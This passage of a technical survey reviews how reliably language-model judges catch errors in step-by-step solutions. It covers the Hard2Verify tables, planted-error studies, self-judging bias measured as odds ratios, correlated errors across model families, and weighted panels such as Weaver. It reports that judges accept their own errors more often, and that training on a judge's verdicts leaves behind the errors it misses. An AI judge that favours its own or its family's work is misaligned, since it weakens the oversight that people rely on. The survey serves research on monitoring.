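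- In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that take several inferences to answer, two annotators disagreed about whether the final answer was correct in only 0.3% of responses. They disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9%, partly because each response has several steps to disagree about.

Having the same people label the same steps again some weeks later could separate careless mistakes from differences in standards, because the mistakes would vary between sessions and each person's standard would stay the same. The distinction matters for rater models because adding annotators can average out mistakes but not differences in standards. If half of all experts demand a proof where the other half accept a plausible claim, more annotators will only show how common each standard is.

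### Model judges on olympiad solutions

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues set a strict standard in advance. They collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review one. Every solution went through three rounds of review. The annotators could use language models, so their labels may not be fully independent of the models' judgments.

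They labelled 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong, including every step that relied on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 judges on the same steps. The table shows a selection.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's index | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 0.73 | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 0.67 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 67% | 5% | 0.62 | 81.1% |
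| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% | 0.56 | 78.1% |
| o4-mini | 52% | 3% | 0.50 | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 0.41 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 0.12 | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% | 0.09 | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22% | 10% | 0.12 | 55.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26% | 48% | −0.23 | 38.5% |

The general language models differ mainly in how many errors they catch. The detection rate falls from 79% for GPT-5 to 10% for Llama 3.3, while the false-alarm rate never exceeds 12%, so weak judges fail because they accept nearly every step, including the incorrect ones.

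Skywork-PRM-7B, a small process reward model, flags correct steps as errors almost twice as often as it flags wrong ones. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that most judges are better than chance, and a panel with several judges like this one could violate that assumption.

The larger PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, has an F1 of 78.3 for finding the first error on *ProcessBench*, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems and longer solutions from stronger models, and experts did not remove the disputed cases by vote. It also counts an unjustified step as wrong. A PRM that had learned a looser standard would lose points even if it understood the mathematics equally well, so the drop reflects both weaker judgement and a stricter definition of an error.

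Noticing that a solution is flawed is easier than finding the flaw. GPT-5 flagged at least one step in 94% of the flawed solutions, but when the prompt asked for the first error, it named the right step in only 63%. Its F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the prompt instead asked for a label on every step and the researchers took the first "wrong" as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, but some weaker judges lost as much. More reasoning before the verdict also helped. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from low to high increased its F1 for labelling individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6.

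### Models that judge their own solutions

Pandit and colleagues also compared how the three solvers judged their own solutions and each other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. This suggests a bias in its own favour, although the errors in Gemini's solutions may be harder to spot, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in those solutions. All three judges caught the largest share of errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions. As a judge, Claude accepted almost all correct steps and caught few errors, whichever model had written the solution.

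The researchers then asked whether judging is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right when solving it with the share it labelled correctly when judging that same solution. The share labelled correctly was usually higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that a judge can be weaker than the model it judges.

This comparison is a weak test. A judge that accepts every step is right about exactly the correct steps, so its two shares are equal. The second share exceeds the first once the judge catches more errors than it raises false alarms, even if it misses most of the errors. In the same data, the models that caught the most errors were roughly those best at solving hard problems, but the link is not strict. *AdvancedMathBench* reports that skill at writing advanced proofs and skill at checking them follow different patterns across models.

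### Scores in 2026

Newer models have replaced the best judges in the *Hard2Verify* table, but they still make many errors on step-level tests. *LSR-Ben* reports F1 scores for finding the first error, both on its own science and logic problems and on *ProcessBench*. The three general models in the table use extended reasoning.

| Judge | *ProcessBench* | *LSR-Ben* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
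| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |

On *ProcessBench* the PRM scores close to the much newer general models, but outside mathematics it is far behind. Its *ProcessBench* score and those of the general models may also be too high. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes two of the four *ProcessBench* sets as effectively saturated and warns that models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training. It uses *Hard2Verify* instead, as the hardest public dataset of this kind that its authors know of.

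With extended reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 was more often too strict than too lenient. It flagged a step before the first error in 42% of the flawed *LSR-Ben* solutions and went past the first error in 18%. The four best PRMs averaged 23% and 53%, respectively. *LSR-Ben* notes that all types of judge are less accurate on flawed solutions than on correct ones, and concludes that judges tend to overlook errors. This doesn't follow for GPT-5.5, because a judge has to name the exact step on a flawed solution, and GPT-5.5 mostly failed by naming one that was too early.

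Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning was the best of 20 judges on the agent tasks of *AgentProcessBench*. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of task records. The best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on these two measures. Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two strong judges, one closed and one open, and found that both labelled steps "correct" too often. Neutral steps were the hardest for them to label, perhaps because the value of an exploratory search often becomes clear only later.

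For whole proofs, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models again accepted more flawed proofs. In some cases, the prompt mattered more than the model. One prompt asking for step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%, possibly because a step that looks inconsistent on its own can make sense within the whole proof.

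### Strictness and skill

Researchers can therefore change part of a judge's leniency, which is much like an examiner's severity in a Rasch model. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) does this by adjusting a model's internal activations while it judges. With this adjustment, Qwen3-8B overtook the larger Qwen3-14B on *Hard2Verify*.

Such gains in F1 don't necessarily mean that a judge has become better at telling flawed solutions from correct ones. F1 rewards a balance between the share of errors caught and the share of correct solutions accepted, so it can rise a lot through better balance alone. Suppose a judge catches 20% of errors and accepts 95% of correct solutions. Its F1 is 33 and its Youden index is 0.15. If we make it stricter, so that it catches 50% of errors and accepts 65% of correct solutions, its F1 rises to 57 but its Youden index is still 0.15.

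Strict judges also need protection against false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has its judge re-examine every step it flags and withdraw the flag if the objection turns out to be mistaken. The paper tests this on 21 research-level proofs that experts had classified as valid or invalid. The judge had trouble with proofs that presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style. Re-examining steps helps little with these proofs, because the judge lacks the knowledge to recognise the claims as false.

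### Planted errors

Researchers who plant an error know where it is without asking experts. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step. In each, a language model rewrote one step from the middle of the solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. Three judges then saw either the rewritten step with everything before it, or the whole solution. The researchers also ran both tests on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

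| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step:** detection rate | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| **One step:** false-alarm rate | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole solution:** flawed solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| **Whole solution:** right step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| **Whole solution:** original solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 catches the most errors in the one-step test, but it also flags more correct steps than the other two judges, and its Youden index of 0.65 is the lowest of the three. When the judges see whole solutions, they flag about nine in ten of the flawed ones, but also 40% to 55% of the originals. Some of these flags may be justified, because the originals may contain errors that the PRM800K labels missed.

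In Mittal and Arike's study, judges tended to name a step before the planted error, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. In the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues, judges named a step after the error more often than one before it. The difference could arise because Mittal and Arike changed one step and left the rest of the solution as it was, so the error had no effects in later steps for a judge to notice.

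Planted errors also seem to be much easier to catch than natural ones. GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the planted errors but only 14% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, while o4-mini caught 92% and 52%, respectively. The *Hard2Verify* problems are harder, which must account for some of the gap. But a step rewritten to plant an error also often contains a changed number or operator that contradicts the line above it. Steps where o4-mini caught an error averaged 0.24 mathematical symbols per unit of text, compared with 0.14 where it missed one. Errors in ordinary words were easier to overlook. The detection rate for planted errors is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the rate for natural ones.

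### Missing steps

Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges notice gaps. They deleted 10% to 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of these steps missing, the judges still gave average ratings of 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference rating of 2.2. They also ranked solutions poorly by completeness, with correlations to the reference ratings no higher than 0.33. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the deleted steps, and no human ratings were available to check them. A competent reader can fill in some gaps, so a high rating isn't always a mistake.

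Judges also miss gaps in natural solutions. Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, and found that it repeatedly accepted incomplete arguments. For example, it missed two gaps that the human annotators caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4 had split a proof into cases and left one out.

People struggle with omissions too, at least when they are not experts. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 crowd workers each read one explanation of a model's moral judgement about an image and a short text. Some explanations lacked an important premise, while others contradicted themselves or contained invented details. The researchers then asked six models to find the same errors.

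| Type of explanation | Flagged by people | Flagged by models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also flagged 15.5% of the explanations without an error, so their Youden index was only 0.24 for omissions, compared with 0.54 for contradictions. Tone affected them too, and they flagged 50% of hedged explanations and 41% of confident ones. These were moral judgements about images, so the exact rates can't be applied to mathematics. But in any subject, a reader can point to the words that contradict each other, which isn't possible with a missing premise.

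Asking a model several times did little to fix this. In five attempts per explanation, the model found 42% of the omissions at least once, while it found every contradiction every time. The wording of the question had a larger effect:

| Prompt | Omissions caught | False alarms | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.11 |
| Description of the error types | 79% | 20% | 0.59 |
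| Question specifically about omissions | 90% | 50% | 0.40 |

Park and colleagues stress the trade-off between catching omissions and raising false alarms. The last prompt showed this trade-off, but the second prompt caught far more omissions than the first with no extra false alarms. Judges may miss many gaps simply because nobody has told them that a gap counts as an error.

Omissions are also hard to record with step labels. According to the *Hard2Verify* guidelines, when a proof leaves out a whole case, there is no concrete step to mark. Judges who notice the same gap may then flag different steps, which a rater model will count as disagreement. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* avoids this problem with a separate completeness label for the whole response. Its two annotators disagreed about completeness in only 5% of responses, though they could have agreed because they overlooked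 the same gaps.

### What an audit can measure

All these studies measure a judge's error rates on a particular collection of solutions, and enough labels can make those measurements precise. GPT-5's detection rate on *Hard2Verify* comes from 780 wrong steps. If the steps were independent, the rate's standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the steps come from only 158 flawed solutions, and a single early error can make every later step wrong.

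But these rates depend on the solutions as much as on the judge. The same judges caught more of Claude Sonnet 4's errors than of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Training a policy model on a judge's verdicts also changes the solutions, so that a larger share of the remaining errors are ones the judge tends to miss. Suppose a judge catches 90% of calculation slips and 30% of unjustified claims, and the policy model makes 100 errors of each type. The judge's detection rate is 60%. If training removes exactly the errors that the judge catches, 10 slips and 70 unjustified claims remain. The same judge's detection rate on these is 38%, so the 60% measured in an audit before training would be too high.

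Even if a judge's error rates stay the same, its flags become less reliable as the policy model improves. On *Hard2Verify*, where 42% of steps are wrong, 91% of the steps GPT-5 flags are wrong. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only 5% of steps wrong, the share of flagged steps that are wrong would fall to 42%, so most flags would be false alarms. Researchers have to label new solutions from the trained model to know how a judge performs on it.

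## Measurements: when the judge shares the policy model's mistakes

A judge's detection rate also depends on who wrote the solution. This matters in training because the judge is often the policy model itself or a close relative, and it may miss the very errors that the policy model makes. The quantity to measure is

a_jg = P(judge j accepts a step, given that the step is wrong and model g wrote it)

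This is 1 minus judge j's detection rate on model g's errors. It can be high for three reasons:

- The judge is lenient and accepts most errors from any author.
- The author is persuasive, in the sense that its errors get past most judges.
- There is a *bond* between the two, so that the judge accepts this author's errors more often than its leniency and the author's persuasiveness would predict.

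When the possible bond is between a model and its own work, a simple model adds the three causes on the log-odds scale:

ln [ a_jg / (1 − a_jg) ] = l_j + s_g + b_j × self

Here l_j is the judge's leniency, s_g is the author's persuasiveness, b_j is the bond, and "self" is 1 if the judge wrote the step and 0 otherwise. Suppose models A and B judge their own and each other's errors, with these made-up acceptance rates:

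| | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 75% | 50% |
| Judge B | 43% | 50% |

B may have a bond with its own work even though both judges accept half of B's errors, because A may be more lenient than B. To remove the effects of leniency and persuasiveness, we multiply the odds that each model accepts its own errors, then divide by the product of the odds that each accepts the other's: (3 × 1) / (1 × 0.75) = 4. If the two bonds are equally strong, each doubles the odds of acceptance. Estimating the bonds separately requires at least three models, because two models give four acceptance rates for five unknowns, while three give nine rates for eight unknowns.

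Most of the available evidence concerns whole answers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues report step-level results by the model that wrote the solution, but these results don't show whether a judge misses errors because it shares that model's mistakes or because that model's errors are persuasive to judges in general.

### Persuasive authors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. When a stronger model had written the answers, judges caught a far smaller share of the errors and accepted a slightly larger share of the correct answers. The difficulty of a problem mainly affected the share of correct answers that judges accepted. It had no consistent effect on the share of errors they caught, so the drop for stronger models does not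 seem to arise because those models make mistakes only on hard problems.

Filtering answers with a judge can make a weak model look better. When GPT-4o discarded the answers it considered wrong, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 76%.

Judges may miss persuasive errors because they work within the author's framing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined reviews in which a critic endorsed a wrong answer. In 85% to 100% of them, the critic had adopted the author's rule or way of dividing up the problem and checked the answer against that instead of the original question. A step judge may be more exposed to this because it has usually read and accepted the author's earlier steps.

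### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake when they answer questions themselves. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked at the questions both got wrong.

| | HELM | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
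| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Actual average agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs that agreed more than at random | 97.5% | 100% |

More accurate models agreed more often. On HELM, the regression predicts 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average ones. Sharing a company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture added 8. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the errors of the more accurate models were again more alike. Using judges from different companies therefore gives only limited protection against shared errors.

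The random baseline overstates how surprising the agreement is, because some wrong options attract more errors than others. If one wrong option attracted 75% of errors and the other two attracted 15% and 10%, two models that chose independently would also agree about 60% of the time. Faulty answer keys could add to the agreement among accurate models, since the key would mark these models wrong when they agreed on the right answer. Options that attract many errors are still a problem for oversight, because a judge that picks the same wrong option as the policy model will accept the error.

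Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family, and underestimated that of stronger ones. Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly and, when it and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. A weaker model that gets 60% right and fails every question the judge fails would score 72%. A stronger model that gets 90% right and fails only questions the judge also fails would score 86%.

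| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 60% + 12% = 72% | 12/40 = 30% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 80% + 6% = 86% | 6/10 = 60% |

The judge underrates the stronger model but accepts twice as large a share of its errors. A low overall score therefore doesn't mean that the judge is catching the model's mistakes.

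### Measuring similarity between judge and author

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity called CAPA. It extends an older measure, *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Both measures have the form

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

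where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. CAPA changes what counts as agreement. Two different wrong answers are a disagreement, and the models' probabilities for each option replace their single top choices.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. They are both right on 70% and both wrong on 10%. Error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.38, whichever wrong options they choose. If we use only their top choices, CAPA is 0.31 when they choose the same wrong option on 6% of all questions, and 0.13 when they never do. With binary step labels, two judges who are both wrong about a step must have given the same verdict, so CAPA differs from error consistency only in using the judges' probabilities.

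Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This held after controlling for the models' true accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). These scores combine correct and wrong answers, so they don't show how much of the favouritism comes from accepting wrong answers.

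They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. In a separate experiment, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two were less similar. All these results are correlations, because nobody has a way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

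### Self, same-family and cross-family judging

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares how judges perform on their own answers, on answers from other models in the same family, and on answers from other families. It covers 37 models and nine benchmarks, from logic puzzles to factual knowledge. It measures a judge's benefit by the *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, then 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 points. If the judge instead accepts only 20% of the wrong answers, the gain is 27 points.

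Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Post-training for reasoning increased this difference in the two Qwen generations that Lu and colleagues tested. It raised Qwen3's accuracy at solving problems by 35 points, but made it more likely to accept its own wrong answers.

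To test whether similarity mattered beyond family names, the researchers compared the text of the models' solutions. The more similar the judge's solutions were to the policy model's, the more of the policy model's errors the judge accepted, both within and across families. Similarity clearly reduced the gain only across families, because gains within families were already too small to show a strong trend.

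Part of the difference between self-judging and cross-family judging comes from the strength of the author (the model that wrote the solution) rather than from mistakes it shares with the judge. When a strong model judges itself, the author is also strong and its errors are hard to catch, while the other families include weaker authors. A strong author also has less room to improve, since one that is right 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 points. Strong reasoning models may also have caught many of their errors while writing the solution, which leaves fewer easy ones for another pass by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

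The *CriticBench* benchmark (2024) found that weaker models sometimes evaluate a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model does. Either shared mistakes or leniency could explain this, so a test for shared mistakes has to hold fixed both the judge's leniency and the persuasiveness of the answers.

### The bond as an odds ratio

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on questions about medical images. Six open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from five datasets. The researchers collected all 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one in a new session, without telling them which model had written it. This gave 122,364 verdicts, and any that accepted an answer was a mistake because all the answers were wrong.

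They fitted a more detailed version of the formula at the start of this section. It has terms for the judge, the author, the dataset and the judge's own answers, and random effects for each question, each answer and each question-judge pair. The odds ratio e^b is the factor by which the odds of accepting a wrong answer rise when the judge wrote it.

A judge that generally prefers its own answers could produce the same result. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 600 correct and 600 wrong answers, and measured how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers. The last two columns of the table show this difference in percentage points.

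| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36 | 10 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 6 | 13 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13 | 14 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 19 | 5 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18 | 8 |

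All six models are clearly more likely to accept their own errors than equally persuasive errors from other models. If a judge accepts another model's wrong answer with probability 30%, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts its own with probability 50%, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means it does so with probability 79%.

Much of this effect is a general preference for the judge's own answers. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. In the terms used for step judges, the detection rate is 0.176 lower and the false-alarm rate 0.105 lower on the judge's own answers, which lowers Youden's index by 0.07 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.12). The increases in acceptance for wrong and correct answers differ by 26 points for Gemma but are almost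 equal for Qwen and MedGemma.

The odds ratios are the most direct evidence that the judge's mistakes are linked to the policy model's, but they were measured on small models and on whole answers about images. The judges were also poor at this task, accepting 71% of all wrong answers. The link may be weaker for better judges, because a judge that can work out the correct answer has less reason to rely on its first impression. The experiment also doesn't show whether the link comes from a shared blind spot or from a familiar style of answer.

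### A fresh session or a second model

A model might judge its own work well if it didn't know the work was its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models without reasoning training by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the correct final answer when the error was in their own response. At that rate, a model that recovered from 60% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of this gap, so the models could often correct the error but didn't.

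When Tsui showed models natural errors, which they had made and left uncorrected, as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. A new context therefore helps much more with planted errors than with a model's own. This fits the medical study, in which the link remained even though every judgement took place in a new session with the author hidden.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by a fresh session of the same model with review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. Claude and three other models reviewed the work. The scores are F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

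| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1 |
| Claude, new session | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4, same information as Claude in a new session | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same information | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same information | 27.0 |

None of the other reviewers differed significantly from Claude in a new session. Using a second model did change which errors the reviews found. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair (76 compared with 82, out of 145 in the files where this comparison was possible), so much of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

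The two models' misses were also not independent. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had missed errors independently, we would expect both to miss the same 54 errors, but they shared 65 misses. Some errors may have been harder for any reviewer to notice.

This experiment provides little evidence about shared natural mistakes, because Claude planted the errors deliberately. The automatic matcher could credit a review for naming the right line without identifying the problem. It may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it compared them with Korean descriptions and Claude often wrote in English. The errors are individual defects, so the study is closer to step judging than studies of whole answers are, but the defects are not steps in an argument.

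Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model without asking it for a verdict. They measure how surprised it is by the first model's answer. If the second model gives the T tokens (pieces of words) of the answer probabilities p₁, …, p_T, its surprise is the *perplexity*

exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p_t )

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a perplexity of 1.2, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 give a perplexity of 10. On multiple-choice exam questions, a wrong answer had higher perplexity than a correct one 73% of the time on average. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time, because it is low when the model is confidently wrong.

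The seven models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters. The advantage also varied by task. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions from a supplied text, its own perplexity ranked 89% of such pairs correctly, compared with 77% for Qwen-7B's. The method also fails when both models are confident in the same wrong answer, because the second model assigns the error low perplexity. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest this will happen more often with accurate models.

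### Narrower questions and outside evidence

Another way to try to reduce shared mistakes is to make the judge solve the problem before it sees the answer. In the medical study, when the model solved problems again without seeing its first attempts, it corrected only 8% of its 1,503 wrong answers and usually repeated the same or a compatible error.

Jin and colleagues therefore replaced the general question "Is this correct?" with a narrower one. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that the judge has accepted:

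1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
3. In a new session, it answers that question without seeing either answer.
4. It decides which answer the observation supports, without knowing which was the original. If the observation does not support the original, the judge withdraws its acceptance.

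The table compares this with other methods, using results averaged over the six models and five datasets. The last two columns are derived from the published error rates and balanced accuracies.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-judging | 73% | 16% | 0.11 |
| Solve again and compare | 90% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Describe the evidence first, then judge | 59% | 26% | 0.16 |
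| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% | 0.22 |

MirageCheck doubled Youden's index, so the narrower question helped the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But MirageCheck also rejected more than twice as many correct answers. The judge therefore remained weak, and much of the fall in accepted errors happened because it was stricter.

Tools can provide evidence that the model didn't have when it wrote the answer. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long office and programming tasks, using the same model as author and judge. The model made ten attempts at each task. In one session, it then used source files and code to settle claims on which the attempts differed. In another, it looked for evidence against claims they shared. In a third, it combined the findings and revised the best attempt. Compared with a single attempt, average scores rose by 6.2 points for Gemini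 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The search for shared errors was necessary because agreement between attempts was a poor guide to correctness. In one benchmark, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. Access to the files and tools without the checking procedure produced only about half of the improvement in choosing between attempts.

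This is the strongest evidence that a model can usefully check its own work. The checks concern individual claims, so they are more like step judgements than like verdicts on whole answers. But a source file can settle a disputed revenue figure, and code can check a calculation in a mathematical solution. When a proof contains an unjustified step, the judge often has only its own reasoning to rely on.

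### Measuring the bond on steps

The odds ratios for whole answers can't be applied directly to steps. A judge of a whole answer can solve the problem itself and reject any answer that differs from its own, even if it never finds the mistake. A step judge has to find the mistake, so the blind spots it shares with the policy model matter more. But judging a step is a narrower question, and in the medical study narrower questions made self-judging more accurate.

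*Hard2Verify* already has the data for a first estimate, because its three solvers also served as judges, and three is the minimum needed to estimate each bond separately. If the 780 wrong steps were divided equally among the solvers, all verdicts were independent, and judges accepted about 30% of errors, the standard error of each log odds ratio would be about 0.21. The smallest bond in the medical study, an odds ratio of 2.32, is 0.84 on the log scale and would be easy to detect.

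However, the verdicts are not independent, because the wrong steps come from only 158 flawed solutions. If a judge always accepted or flagged all the errors in a solution together, the standard error would rise to about 0.47, and a bond of 2.32 would be hard to distinguish from no bond. To measure the bond well, experts would need to label more solutions from each author, even if they labelled fewer steps in each.

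## Experiments: combining the verdicts of several judges

A model tends to miss its own errors, so researchers often ask several models to judge the same work and then combine their verdicts. The results vary widely. A system that weights 33 mostly weak judges chose far better answers than a majority vote did. A panel of nine strong models, however, was barely more accurate than its best member and was sometimes less accurate.

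No published experiment seems to have fitted a rater model to several judges' verdicts on individual steps and checked the result against expert labels. The available evidence comes from judging whole answers and from other tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another.

### Weighting 33 weak judges

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe Weaver, a system that chooses among many solutions to the same problem. In their main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 solutions to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The 33 judges were reward models and prompted language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Weaver combines their scores in five steps:

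1. *Rescale.* It stretches each judge's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. *Turn scores into votes.* A score above a cut-off counts as a vote for "correct". The cut-off comes from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions.
3. *Drop uninformative judges.* If between 20% and 80% of the solutions are correct, Weaver drops any judge that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of them.
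4. *Estimate accuracies.* It counts how often each pair of judges gives each combination of votes. It then finds the error rates that best reproduce these counts, assuming conditional independence. The labelled sample supplies the share of correct solutions.
5. *Choose.* It computes the probability that each solution is correct from its votes, as in the Dawid-Skene model, and returns the most probable one.

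The fourth step is close to the three-judge calculation of Jaffe and colleagues, but it uses a known base rate. It also requires most of the judges to be better than chance, which is one reason to drop the weakest.

The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First solution | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models' scores | 69.1% |
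| Most common answer among the 100 solutions | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

The majority vote in the third row is a vote among the 100 solutions and uses no judges. Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between this vote and a perfect choice.

Weaver's lead of 18.6 points over plain averaging overstates the benefit of weighting, because the plain average used only ten judges. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same judges, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Combining judges also beat the best single judge by up to 8.5 points. The gain levelled off as they added more judges, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

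### How much labelling Weaver needs

A more obvious approach is to fit the weights directly to labelled solutions, for example by logistic regression. This beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 points when every solution was labelled, but accuracy fell by 20.1% on average when only 1% were, because so few examples can't determine 33 weights reliably.

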